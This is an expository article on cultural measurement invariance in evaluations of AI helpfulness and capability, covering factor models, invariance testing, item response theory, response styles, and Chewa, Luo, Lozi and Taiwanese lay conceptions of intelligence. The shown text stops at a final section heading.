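# Cultural measurement invariance in evaluations of helpful and capable AI

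## What it means for a score to mean the same thing in two cultures

A test, questionnaire or rating scale has measurement invariance if respondents with the same level of the underlying quality get the same expected score, whatever their country, language or other group. Psychologists and survey researchers developed the idea to tell when comparisons of intelligence, attitudes or values between populations are sound. AI evaluation now faces the same problem, because companies and researchers judge AI systems by ratings from people in many countries and by tests in many languages, and compare the scores as though a 4 in one place meant the same as a 4 in another.

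Psychologists call an underlying quality, such as helpfulness or mathematical ability, a construct. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from answers, and the inference can go wrong in different ways in different cultures.

Suppose people in Argentina and Japan read the same chatbot answer and rate its helpfulness from 1 to 5, averaging 4.1 in Argentina and 3.6 in Japan. The Japanese raters may have got less help from the answer. They may have found it just as useful but give top marks sparingly. Or the Japanese word for "helpful" in the questionnaire may imply more tact than the Spanish one, and the answer was blunt. The averages are consistent with all three explanations, and more ratings of the same kind would make the averages more precise without showing which explanation is right.

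In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) played clips from MusicGen, a model that turns text into music, to 361 listeners in Argentina, Italy and Japan. The model had made the clips from taste prompts (sweet, sour, bitter, salty), and listeners rated them on twelve 1–5 scales for taste, emotion and temperature. Average ratings differed between the countries, but the overall difference disappeared when the researchers subtracted each listener's own mean and divided by that listener's own spread. They attributed much of the apparent difference to scale use. The procedure can't establish that, because it gives every listener a mean of zero and so removes any overall difference between countries, whether it came from marking habits or from real perception. The pattern of which clip went with which taste survived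 the rescaling, and this is better evidence of a real difference because generous or stingy marking can't account for it. Italian and Japanese listeners mostly heard rough, dissonant clips as sour, while Argentine listeners heard them as bitter.

### Where the scores come from

Most claims about how good a model is rest on preference ratings or benchmarks. A preference rating is a person's score for a model's answer, or a choice between answers. For *CARE* (2025), a collection of culture-specific questions, native speakers scored answers from 1 to 10. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four answers to each everyday request. Developers use this kind of data to rank models and also to train them, often through a reward model, a second model that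 learns from the ratings to score new answers. Raters' scoring habits therefore affect training as well as rankings, as *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) points out.

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Even this simple average involves a decision about what the benchmark measures. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Averaging over all the questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though no theory of general ability justifies that weighting. To cover other languages, researchers commonly translate the same questions and compute the same average.

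### The definition

The standard formal definition comes from William Meredith's work of 1993. In the notation of Sühr and colleagues it reads:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the observed score, ξ (xi) is the construct, y is a level of the construct, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once you know a respondent's level of the construct, their group gives no further information about the score. The whole distribution of scores at each level, including its spread, must therefore be the same across groups. For comparing averages, it is enough that the expected score at each level is the same across groups.

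*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) stresses that invariance makes groups' scores comparable but not necessarily equal. Two countries can have very different averages on an invariant measure, and they can have identical averages on one that lacks invariance if measurement bias happens to cancel out a real difference between them.

To see where distortion gets in, researchers use the factor model, which treats the answer to a question (an item, in the jargon) as a straight-line function of the construct:

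X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α is the score an item gets when the construct is at zero. The loading λ is how much the score rises for each unit of the construct, and ε is error. A questionnaire has several items, each with its own intercept and loading. Averaging the equation over a group removes the error term, since errors average out to zero, and leaves

group mean = α + λ × (mean of the construct in that group)

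Only the last term on the right describes the people or systems under study. The intercept and the loading describe how the item works, and if either differs between countries, the observed means will differ even if the last term is the same.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers distinguish three levels, each stricter than the one before.

Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same concepts in every group. If six questions reflect warmth and four reflect trust in one country, they do so in the other too. This is evidence that the questionnaire measures a similar concept in both countries, but it is not enough to justify comparing their scores.

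Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so a one-unit increase in the construct changes the score by the same amount in every culture. Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, liken this to the Kelvin and Celsius scales, which have degrees of the same size but zero points 273 degrees apart. If one city reports its temperature in Kelvin and another in Celsius, someone who doesn't know the offset can't tell which is warmer, but can tell that both have warmed by ten degrees since the morning. Metric invariance likewise lets researchers compare differences and relationships across cultures. In the example that Leitgöb and colleagues use, researchers could compare how attitudes toward immigration change with age in Germany and in the United States, but couldn't say which country is more welcoming.

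To compare averages across cultures, researchers need scalar invariance, which requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Strict invariance also requires equal error variances, but most applied studies skip it because comparing averages doesn't depend on it.

The usual test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which goes back to Karl Jöreskog in 1971. The researcher specifies which items belong to which factor and fits that model to all groups at once, letting each group have its own loadings and intercepts. An acceptable fit supports configural invariance. The researcher then refits the model with the loadings forced to be equal across groups, and then with the intercepts forced to be equal as well. Each constraint normally worsens the fit, so the researcher decides whether to accept it based on how much worse the fit becomes.

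Researchers mostly use two indexes to judge how well a model fits. The comparative fit index (CFI) has a maximum of 1 and compares the model with one in which the items are uncorrelated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and lower is better. *Measurement Invariance of Screening Measures of Anxiety, Depression, and Level of Functioning*, a study of older Americans in four languages, follows the common conventions: a CFI above .90 is adequate and above .95 good, an RMSEA below .08 is adequate and below .05 good, and a new constraint is acceptable if neither index worsens by more than .01. The older chi-square test often rejects a constraint because of trivial misfit when samples are large.

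*Invariance and item bias of the Mental Health Continuum Short-Form* tests a well-being questionnaire in South Africa on first-year students who speak Afrikaans, English, Sesotho or Setswana. The CFI was .940 for the configural model, .936 with equal loadings and .923 with equal intercepts. The last step lowered the CFI by .013, more than the .01 that the usual rule allows, so scalar invariance failed. The RMSEA, however, rose by only .004, which was within its own limit. When the researchers released a single constraint, the CFI was .926, a drop of exactly .010, which just passes. A few thousandths of an index therefore decided whether the four language groups' averages could be compared, and the cutoffs don't deserve that much trust. According to *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences*, the .01 rules generalize poorly because the normal spread of such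 differences varies with the model and the data, and researchers would do better to simulate a cutoff for their own case.

Relaxing a few constraints is standard practice. Under partial invariance, some items may differ as long as at least two, the minimum methodologists usually name, keep equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies that found partial invariance insufficient and a more recent simulation that found it adequate under a range of conditions. Some survey researchers reject the whole invariance requirement as too strict.

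Few instruments for rating AI have gone through these steps. The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale has. It consists of ten statements, such as "The system understood my needs", that users rate on sliders after interacting with a system. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an English and a Chinese version on 400 participants and found support for all three levels of invariance. Both samples rated empathic behavior about equally, but the Chinese participants rated non-empathic behavior substantially higher. Because the results supported scalar invariance, this gap may reflect a real difference in perception. The researchers suggest that cultures differ more in how they perceive a lack of empathy than in how they perceive its presence.

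Factor analysis compares items with one another, so it detects an item that shifts differently from the others. It can miss a response habit that shifts all ten together, because that looks the same as a shift in the construct. If Chinese participants were reluctant to drag any slider to the bottom, their ratings of a cold system would rise on every item and their ratings of a warm one would hardly change. The study found this pattern, and passing the test doesn't rule out that explanation.

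### An invented example

Suppose raters in three countries judge answers from two models, P and Q, on one item, "This answer helped me," using a 1–5 scale. Quality has its own scale, where 0 is a middling answer and 1 is a clearly better one. In every country, P's answers have quality 0 and Q's have quality 1. This example ignores error.

| | Country A (intercept 3.0, loading 1) | Country B (intercept 2.5, loading 1) | Country C (intercept 3.0, loading 0.5) |
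|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, quality 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Model Q, quality 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Q's lead over P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Between A and B, only the intercept differs. Both models score half a point lower in B although they are just as good there, so a developer who concluded that users in B get worse service would be wrong. Q's lead over P is measured correctly in both countries. Between A and C, the loading differs. P looks the same in both, but Q's lead looks half as large in C, as if the improvement had only partly reached users there. Q scores 3.5 in both B and C for unrelated reasons, so a single average doesn't reveal which parameter differs.

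The problem is worse when each model's raters come from a different country. If model R has quality 0.3 and gets all its ratings from country A, and model S has quality 0.6 and gets all its ratings from country B, then R scores 3.3 and S scores 3.1, so the weaker model ranks higher.

A popular way around this is to have people choose between two answers instead of scoring each. If the qualities of the answers are q and p, the choice depends on the difference between what the two would have scored:

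(α + λq) − (α + λp) = λ(q − p)

The intercept, which captures any general harshness or generosity, cancels out of the comparison, but the loading λ remains. Suppose the chance of choosing Q follows the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which statisticians usually apply to choices. Then raters choose Q 73% of the time in country A, where λ(q − p) is 1, and 62% of the time in country C, where it is 0.5. The quality gap q − p is the same in both countries, but raters in C respond to it less sharply or decide more at random.

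Choosing between two answers also doesn't remove differences in meaning. *Culture is Everywhere* reports that Western readers often prefer concise and linear writing, while some East Asian countries sometimes favor a more dialectical style. If "better" means "gets to the point" in one country and "weighs the matter from several sides" in another, raters in the two countries can pick opposite winners from the same pair, and both results are accurate. In the music study, listeners also heard pairs of clips, one from the original MusicGen and one from a version with extra training on tastes, and marked their preference on a slider from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. Argentine and Italian listeners preferred the retrained model, while Japanese listeners showed no clear preference. A general tendency to give low marks can't explain that difference, but it could come from a tendency to stay near the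 middle of a slider or from a different idea of what salty music sounds like.

### Right and wrong answers

Benchmark items are usually right or wrong, and a straight line suits them badly because a probability can't go above 1. Item response theory (IRT) replaces the line with the logistic curve. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give its three common versions, where P is the probability of a correct answer and θ (theta) is the respondent's ability:

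- One parameter (the Rasch model): P = σ(θ − b)
- Two parameters: P = σ(a(θ − b))
- Three parameters: P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of answering correctly without guessing. The discrimination *a* is how sharply the item separates strong respondents from weak ones. The guessing rate *c* is the floor on the probability of a correct answer. For an item with *b* = 0 and a weak respondent with *θ* = −1, the one-parameter model gives a 27% chance of success. With a discrimination of 2, the chance falls to 12%. If discrimination is 1 but the item has four options and blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, the chance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or about 45%. Difficulty corresponds to the intercept in the factor model, and discrimination to the loading.

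An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder or easier for one group than for another at equal ability. The condition of equal ability matters because groups may differ a great deal in ability without any item being unfair. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example of the question "What is the capital of Poland?" It works anywhere as a check on whether pupils know that one fact, but as a measure of general geographical knowledge it favors pupils in central Europe over equally knowledgeable pupils in Australia.

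A common way to find such items is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. The analyst sorts each group's respondents by total score, excludes those who got everything right or everything wrong, and compares the groups at each remaining score. If Australians with four correct answers out of six miss the Poland item more often than Poles with four correct, and the same happens at the other scores, the item is biased. The procedure's weakness is that the total score includes the suspect items.

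The same problem is easier to see in item response theory (IRT). If translation makes every item in a test harder by one unit, a respondent of ability θ answers an item of original difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − (b + 1)), which equals σ((θ − 1) − b). Harder questions and less able respondents therefore produce identical data, and analysts cannot tell them apart from the responses alone. Instead, they choose anchor items, which they assume behave the same in all groups, and use them to put both versions on one scale. Any remaining difference in another item's difficulty counts as differential item functioning (DIF).

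The result is only as reliable as the anchors. Dhar and colleagues use the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varies least across languages. This is a sensible choice, and it avoids assuming that models are equally able in every language. But an item's rank can stay the same while its difficulty rises. If translation made all the anchors harder to the same degree, the resulting drop in scores would appear in the analysis as lower model ability.

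### Three kinds of bias

Cross-cultural psychologists classify the causes of non-equivalence by where they arise. One cause, construct bias, arises when the concept itself differs between cultures. Filial piety, or being a good son or daughter, covers more duties in China than in Western countries, including support for parents in old age. A Western questionnaire would therefore miss part of the Chinese concept, while a Chinese one would include duties that Western respondents hardly associate with filial piety. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) gives another example, happiness, which North Americans tend to derive from personal achievement and East Asians from connectedness with others.

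Method bias comes from how people are tested or how they answer. The samples may differ in schooling, or one group may know the test format better. The setting can also affect answers. For example, French youngsters may be more guarded than Dutch ones in a face-to-face interview about soft drugs, because French law is stricter. Method bias tends to shift all items in the same direction, so it is easily mistaken for a real difference, and a factor analysis can miss it.

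Item bias affects individual questions. The sentence "I feel blue" may have no equivalent in another language, and an item about checking the safety of one's car before a long trip is of little use for assessing students who have no car. Item bias can arise in many places in a translated benchmark, but analysts can at least look for it item by item.

Whether an instrument is biased depends on which cultures are being compared. Van de Vijver and Tanzer observe that a questionnaire may work well for comparing Germans with Danes but fail for comparing Germans with Japanese. A developer who has shown that a helpfulness scale is equivalent in English and German has learned little about whether it is also equivalent in Hindi.

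An older disagreement about how to study cultures underlies construct bias. An emic approach describes a culture in its own categories, while an etic approach applies one set of categories to all cultures. A researcher who asks people in Lagos what makes an assistant good and builds a rating form from their replies takes an emic approach. Sending one helpfulness form to forty countries is an etic approach. An instrument built for one place fits it best but rules out numerical comparison with scores from elsewhere, while a straight translation keeps scores nominally comparable but may miss what matters locally. He and van de Vijver accept that local fit and comparability can be incompatible.

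### Response styles

The best-studied form of method bias is the response style, a habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever the question. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree, extreme responding is the tendency to choose the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding is the tendency to choose the middle. In the factor model, acquiescence raises the intercepts of items that are all worded in the same direction. A habit of choosing the ends raises the loadings, and a habit of avoiding them lowers the loadings.

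Response styles differ between countries, but how much this matters is less clear. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarizes a 26-country study in which Northern and Western Europeans agreed less readily, and Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans more readily. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) counted how often high-school students used each part of a seven-point scale across 57 items. Japanese students chose the midpoint 17.0 times on average, Taiwanese 15.0, Canadians 12.7 and Americans 11.7. Americans chose the extremes 15.0 times on average, and the other three groups about 13. The researchers then collapsed the scale to three points, which removes most of the effect of extreme responding, and later to two by dropping the midpoint. The differences between East Asian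 and North American averages barely changed.

Those differences were large to begin with, mostly between half a point and a full point. Canadians and Americans differed less, and correcting for response style reduced the number of items with a significant difference from more than twenty to 16. Response style is a small distortion that matters when the true difference is also small. Comparisons between leading AI models often depend on small differences, so response style may matter there even though it had little effect on the large differences in this study.

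Response styles also vary with the question format, so an analyst can't treat them as fixed national traits to look up and subtract. In a study that van de Vijver and Tanzer cite, Hispanic Americans chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than white Americans did, but the difference was absent on a ten-point scale. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles*, with data from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, likewise found that different question formats bring out different styles. He and van de Vijver warn that statistical corrections may remove genuine cultural differences along with the response style, which is also the problem with the rescaled music ratings.

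### People as respondents and models as respondents

AI evaluation mixes two situations that need separate treatment, because the words "respondent" and "group" refer to different things in each.

When people from different cultures rate a model's helpfulness, their ratings are meant to measure the answer, whereas an ordinary personality questionnaire measures the person who fills it in. The raters are therefore part of the instrument, and invariance means that an answer of a given quality gets the same expected rating from raters in both countries. *Rating the Raters* (2026) accounts for differences between raters with an extension of the Rasch model. It estimates separate contributions from the thing rated, the items and the raters, so that a harsh rater doesn't lower the estimates for whatever they rated.

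Correcting for harsh raters works if an answer has the same quality for everyone, which is roughly true of spelling but often not of helpfulness. If a chatbot recommends a recipe with ingredients no shop in country B sells, raters there are right to mark it down. An analyst who treats them as harsh and adds half a point removes the information the ratings were supposed to provide. Statistics can't determine whether the construct should be the quality of the answer itself or its usefulness to the person rating it, so the analyst has to decide beforehand.

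Judge models, which are language models that score answers in place of people, are also raters and have their own scoring tendencies. In *CARE*, GPT-4o's scores correlated at .93 with those of native speakers. At the top of the ten-point scale, however, the native speakers mostly gave 9s, while GPT-4o spread its scores more evenly between 9 and 10. A high correlation doesn't rule out such differences. If one judge's scores are always half of another's plus two points, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly even though both the intercept and the loading differ.

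In the other situation, models take a test in several languages, so the models are the respondents and the language versions are the groups. Dhar and colleagues, for instance, treat about a hundred language models as a population of test-takers, each of which answers the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. A model may score lower in Swahili than in English because of translation errors, or because it learned from less Swahili text and is truly worse at mathematics in that language. In the second case, the lower score is correct.

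Scores in different languages aren't always in the same units. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and the same content can take very different numbers of tokens in different languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that scores based on the probability a model gives to a text therefore can't be compared directly across languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's political position, as measured by opinion questionnaires, shifted with the language of the questions. The size of particular shifts, and in some cases their direction, depended on the wording and the questionnaire.

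Researchers also give models questionnaires made for people and compare the scores with human norms. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should test invariance between humans and models before reading the scores as measures of the same traits. The models' answers give good reason to doubt that they are. Many questionnaires contain pairs of opposed statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet," so a person who agrees with one will usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. In people, average agreement with statements keyed in opposite directions correlated between −.69 and −.82. In the models the correlation was positive, from .61 to .81, so a model that agreed with one kind of statement tended to agree with its opposite as well. Response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance in the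 human answers and 81% to 90% in the models' answers.

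## What Chewa and Luo speakers mean by intelligence

Every test of measurement invariance starts from a list of items that somebody chose. If a questionnaire on competence has ten questions about quick thinking and none about reliability, a factor analysis can show that the ten questions work alike in two countries, but not that people in one country would have asked about reliability too. Serpell (1990), in *Audience Culture and Psychological Explanation*, calls questions about the construct "conceptually prior to questions of measurement" and complains that cross-cultural researchers have seldom faced them. He quotes the psychologist Mallory Wober's caricature of what researchers usually ask about other peoples: "how well can they do our tricks?"

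Some researchers have asked people with no training in psychology whom they consider intelligent, and why. Psychologists call the ideas behind these judgments implicit or lay theories of intelligence.

### The Chewa word *nzelu*

Robert Serpell, a European psychologist who has worked almost entirely in Africa, studied what Chewa speakers in Katete district, eastern Zambia, mean by intelligence. Their nearest word for it is *nzelu*. *Understanding Human Abilities in Sub-Saharan African Settings* (Mpofu, Ntinda and Oakland, 2012) describes the method. Village adults who had never been to school said which of the children they knew they would choose for a familiar job, such as running an errand or watching a pot on the fire. They explained their choices by citing specific things the child had done to help, and the answers were then grouped by theme.

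This method lets adults judge children as they ordinarily do, without defining an abstract noun. It also biases the answers, because someone choosing a child for an errand will probably think of reliability before cleverness. Serpell and his colleagues partly offset this by asking directly, *wanzelu ndani?*, or "who has *nzelu*?"

The answers drew on two main ideas. *Chenjela* is cleverness. *Tumikila* is the kind of responsibility a child has when an adult can send them to do something for someone else and they will understand the instruction and carry it out. A related word, *khulupilika*, means trustworthiness. Serpell's 1993 book on the Chewa study, reviewed and quoted in Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, roughly translates the three dimensions of *nzelu* as "wisdom", "cleverness" and "responsibility", and describes the core of the concept as "a conflation of cognitive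 alacrity with social responsibility".

*Nzelu* combines cleverness with social responsibility. In *Africanise early childhood education and care (ECEC) & cultural strengths*, Serpell (2019) recalls asking parents which mattered more; they most often replied that you can't have one without the other. A quick child who wanders off halfway through an errand has *chenjela* (cleverness) but not *nzelu*, and a willing child who muddles the message also falls short. The parents were requiring both qualities, which is stricter than requiring a high average of the two.

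Serpell also followed a group of just over twenty children who entered the village school in 1973, and asked adults to judge them on *nzelu*. The adults considered whether they could send a child on a demanding task, and whether the child was trustworthy, attentive and cooperative, according to Hunger for Culture. Mpofu and colleagues report that in Serpell's research, adults' choices predicted how well children performed village tasks, but the children's performance did not correlate with school achievement. The group was too small to establish that *nzelu* and school marks are unrelated. Among 25 children, a correlation must reach about .40 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate link could easily go unnoticed. Villagers also applied the word to schooling, and Serpell found that most pupils who failed to win a place at secondary school blamed themselves for lacking *nzelu*.

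### Four Luo terms and two kinds of competence

Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, studied a village in rural Kenya and statistically compared local conceptions of intelligence with conventional tests, which the Chewa work had mostly not done. They found that Luo speakers express intelligence mainly through four words. They then asked other children, teachers and adults in the community to rate children on the qualities these words describe, and examined which ratings correlated.

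The ratings appeared to form two latent structures, much like the factors in a factor analysis. The researchers named the structures cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. The table combines their results with the definitions and grouping from Mpofu and colleagues.

| Luo term | Meaning | Latent structure | Correlated with ability tests and school marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rieko* | Smartness, knowledge, skill | Cognitive | Yes |
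| *Paro* | Inventiveness, creativity, persistence at a task | Cognitive | No |
| *Luoro* | Respect and care for others, including obedience and willingness to share | Social-emotional | No |
| *Winjo* | Proper deference to adults, the elderly and people in authority | Social-emotional | No |

Of the two latent structures, only cognitive competence correlated with school marks in English and mathematics and with scores on conventional Western ability tests. A psychologist who used those tests to find the most intelligent children in the village would therefore miss the whole social side of what Luo speakers mean by intelligence. The tests also missed inventiveness and persistence, which belong to the cognitive side, as the row for *paro* shows, so the contrast is not simply between thinking and manners.

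Luo speakers use the word *rieko* for competence in many settings, and they distinguish school *rieko* from *rieko mzungu*, skill with the white man's technology. According to Mpofu and colleagues, only school *rieko* correlated with achievement. Teachers know their pupils' marks and classmates have a fair idea of them, so their ratings may reflect those marks. In that case, the correlation is weak evidence that *rieko* in general resembles what Western tests measure.

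The study also had a practical problem familiar to people who collect ratings of AI. Not every rater knew every child, so a child's average could depend on how strict that child's raters were. Likert scales, on which people choose from a row of graded options, also didn't suit the setting. Grigorenko and colleagues therefore had to devise a new way of analyzing the ratings.

### Knowledge of herbs and knowledge of school subjects

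Ratings measure opinions, so a further study directly tested children on something the villagers valued. *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) reports on 85 children aged 12 to 15, 43 boys and 42 girls, in a village in western Kenya. At any given time, the overwhelming majority had parasitic infections that could interfere with their daily lives. Villagers treat illness with herbal medicines and consider it important to know which to use.

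The test had 22 short stories, each describing an illness. The child had to identify the illness and choose the right herbal treatment. Children also had to name an illness for which a given herb was the preferred remedy. Mpofu and colleagues list the academic measures as achievement tests in English and mathematics, and Raven's Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of an abstract pattern.

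If one general ability drove both kinds of performance, children who did well on one test should have tended to do well on the other. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and they have found it very often among Western mental tests. In the Kenyan study, however, herbal knowledge had either trivial or significantly negative correlations with the academic measures, even after the researchers controlled for the families' socioeconomic status. Mpofu and colleagues later described the two as uncorrelated, which omits the negative correlations.

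With 85 children, a correlation has to be at least .21 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the significant negative correlations must have been about −.21 or stronger. A correlation of −.21 is weak. One score accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the other, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.41 to just below zero. A child who knew a lot about herbs was somewhat more likely to be behind at school, but there must have been many exceptions.

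The herbal test was also imprecise. Its internal consistency, a measure of how well the questions agree with one another, was .60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Measurement error pulls correlations toward zero according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the academic tests had a reliability of .85, a figure assumed here for illustration, the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities would be about .71, and a true correlation of .30 would show up as .21. Some of the trivial correlations could therefore hide a modest positive link. But random error can't explain the negative correlations, because it shrinks correlations without changing their sign.

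Sternberg suggests that children who get further in schoolwork fall behind in practical skills, and the reverse, because the two compete for time. Villagers may see hours spent on one as taken from the other. This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same results. Children who are ill more often see more herbal treatment and miss more school. Age could have a similar effect if older children knew more about herbs and some of them had fallen behind in class. Researchers would need records of illness, attendance and how children spend their days to tell these explanations apart.

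The finding also doesn't show that practical and academic intelligence are separate. The herbal test measures what children have learned, and children can learn different things without differing in their ability to learn. But the finding is strong enough evidence for the narrower conclusion needed here, that school tests in this village were a poor guide to a kind of competence that people depended on. Ranking the children by their school scores would have put some of those who knew the most about herbs near the bottom.

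### Lozi, Taiwanese and other lay theories

The Lozi of western Zambia call intelligence *ngana*. For *The concept of intelligence among the Lozi people of Zambia's Western Province*, Simatende (2014) interviewed 55 people at Lealui, the seat of the Lozi king, after a pilot study with eight villagers nearby. His informants distinguished *ngana tanu*, which a child has from birth, from *ngana takuwanina*, which a person acquires from books and from living with others. One elder said that children recognize the first kind in their games, where they make a child who has plenty of it the village headman and a child who has little the fox, a thieving troublemaker.

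Respect for elders and willingness to help came up often, but so did the ability to support oneself. An elderly woman described someone who harvests five bags of rice and works out how many to sell for clothes, how much to eat and what to keep as seed. This takes a good deal of planning, which no school subject tests. She contrasted people who have good school certificates but spend their lives in nightclubs with the early school-leaver who takes up a hoe and becomes "the father or a mother of the future". Young people's opinions varied. A girl in Grade 11 defined an intelligent person as someone with knowledge who grasps things fast, which is close to the Western idea.

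Simatende concludes that Lozi concepts of intelligence are broader than what school tests measure, and more oriented toward social responsibility. But his informants knew he was a Catholic priest, which may well have led them to stress obedience and respect. He tried to correct for this by asking follow-up questions about the people they had in mind, and by changing the question when an answer seemed influenced by his position, though he had to judge for himself which answers were.

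Lay theories of intelligence outside Africa also include social qualities. For *Taiwanese Chinese Peoples Conceptions of Intelligence*, Yang and Sternberg (1997) asked people in Taiwan to describe an intelligent person, then had people rate the attributes. Ratings of how frequent each attribute was yielded five factors: general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence, intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself), intellectual self-promotion and intellectual self-effacement. The last two concern how people display their ability or hold it back, which a test with right and wrong answers can hardly capture. The review article *Human Abilities* discusses the Taiwanese work alongside older Chinese traditions. The Confucian tradition emphasizes benevolence, doing what is right and lifelong effort in learning, while the Taoist tradition emphasizes humility and full knowledge of oneself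 and one's circumstances.

The choice of noun also matters. In Taiwan, the usual term for artificial intelligence is *rengong zhihui*. *Zhihui* also means wisdom, which Taiwanese people describe differently from intelligence when researchers ask about each.

Western lay people also regard intelligence as partly social. Simatende recounts 1981 research in which Sternberg and colleagues asked Americans in a college library, outside a supermarket and at a railroad station to list intelligent behaviors. The responses included reasoning well and speaking well, but also accepting others as they are and admitting mistakes. Some of the difference between *nzelu* and what intelligence tests measure therefore reflects how differently ordinary people and test designers understand intelligence.

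Different cultural groups sometimes have similar conceptions of intelligence. In *Cross-cultural, gender, and age differences in Singaporean mothers' conceptions of children's intelligence*, 708 mothers of Chinese, Malay and Indian origin rated, on a nine-point scale, how typical each of 55 behaviors was of an intelligent child. The factor structures of the three groups were very similar, with a few specific differences. This resembles configural invariance, the loosest of the three levels, among families who have different languages and religions but live in the same city-state.

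Occupation and setting can matter as much as ethnicity. Wober found that rural Baganda in Uganda described their concept of intelligence, *obugezi*, as slow, while urban Baganda schoolteachers described it as fast. Mpofu and colleagues asked educators in Botswana to rate the abilities students need to succeed at school. Cognitive aptitude averaged 4.05 on a five-point scale, and socialization averaged 3.62. Educators thinking about school put school abilities first, much as Chewa adults thinking about errands mentioned responsibility. Serpell contrasts African farming societies, which expect cooperation and compliance from children, with foraging peoples such as the Hadza, who value autonomy.

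### One word or one quality?

A skeptic could argue that *nzelu* may be one word for two separate qualities, in which case the findings are about Chewa vocabulary and not about the mind. English speakers, for example, call both students and suits smart, but they don't think being well dressed is part of intelligence.

Some of the evidence favors the skeptic. Chewa has *chenjela* for cleverness and *tumikila* for responsibility, so its speakers can evidently tell the two apart. The Kokwet of western Kenya use *ngom* for a child's intelligence, including responsibility and good relations with others, and another word, *keelat*, for sharpness. The Luo ratings split into two latent structures, which wouldn't have happened if raters had treated respect and skill as the same thing. Simatende notes that some psychologists object to putting social and emotional attributes under intelligence at all,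 because this blurs the difference between what people can do and what they are disposed to do.

*Cultural Perceptions of Human Intelligence* (2014) describes two positions behind this dispute. Relativists hold that intelligence is whatever a culture defines or values as intelligent. Universalists such as the psychologist John Berry hold that all people share basic abilities, which develop differently depending on what their surroundings demand, and that cultures differ in which behaviors they call intelligent. The Chewa and Luo findings are compatible with universalism because they describe how people judge each other and don't show whether memory or reasoning works differently in Katete and Chicago.

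The comparison with "smart" is imperfect because "smart" can describe a suit without implying cleverness, whereas the parents in Serpell's study said that a child without responsibility lacks *nzelu*. The word works more like "a good doctor" in English. Medical skill and concern for patients are different qualities, but a patient may refuse to call a doctor good if the doctor has only one of them. Similarly, the skeptic may be right that cleverness and responsibility are two constructs, but a rating of *nzelu* will still depend on both, which is enough to produce construct bias when ratings are compared.

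### "Capable" and "helpful" as ratings of AI

Developers often treat capability and helpfulness as separate constructs. A model is capable if it can solve the problem, and helpful if it does what the user needs in a suitable way. The lay theories suggest that raters in some places may not separate the two, and may count obedience, tact or service to others as part of competence.

Suppose raters read the same answers and agree that model P scores 5 out of 5 for cleverness but 1 for cooperation, because it ignores instructions and lectures the user, while model Q scores 3 for both. Raters who take "capable" to mean clever will prefer P, by 5 to 3. Raters who average the two qualities will give both models a 3. Raters who require both qualities, as the Chewa parents did, will in effect judge each model by its weaker quality and prefer Q, by 3 to 1. The usual factor model would also describe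 this last group badly, because it adds the contributions of the two qualities, so great cleverness can make up for a lack of cooperation.

This is an inference from how people judge one another, mostly how adults judge children, and it needs testing on people who rate AI. It might carry over, because an AI assistant receives instructions and has to carry out a task for someone else, which makes it more like a child on an errand than a candidate in an examination. But many of the informants were villagers, some of whom had never been to school, and the people who rate chatbots are more likely to resemble Wober's urban teachers. Expectations about children also may not extend to machines.

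Researchers could test this directly by giving raters in several countries answers that vary independently in correctness and cooperation. If "capable" ratings rise when an answer follows instructions more closely but is no more correct, cooperation is part of what those raters mean by the word. If correctness raises the ratings only when the answer is also cooperative, they require both. A pleasant manner may influence raters' view of competence anywhere, so the evidence for a cultural difference would be a larger effect of cooperation in one country than in another.

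The researchers would also need to try more than one translation. A Chewa questionnaire that asked about *chenjela* might get ratings much like the English ones, while the same questionnaire with *nzelu* might not. If so, the translator's choice of word would determine whether the two countries' scores measured the same construct.

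## How the form of a test changed the results in Zambia and Liberia

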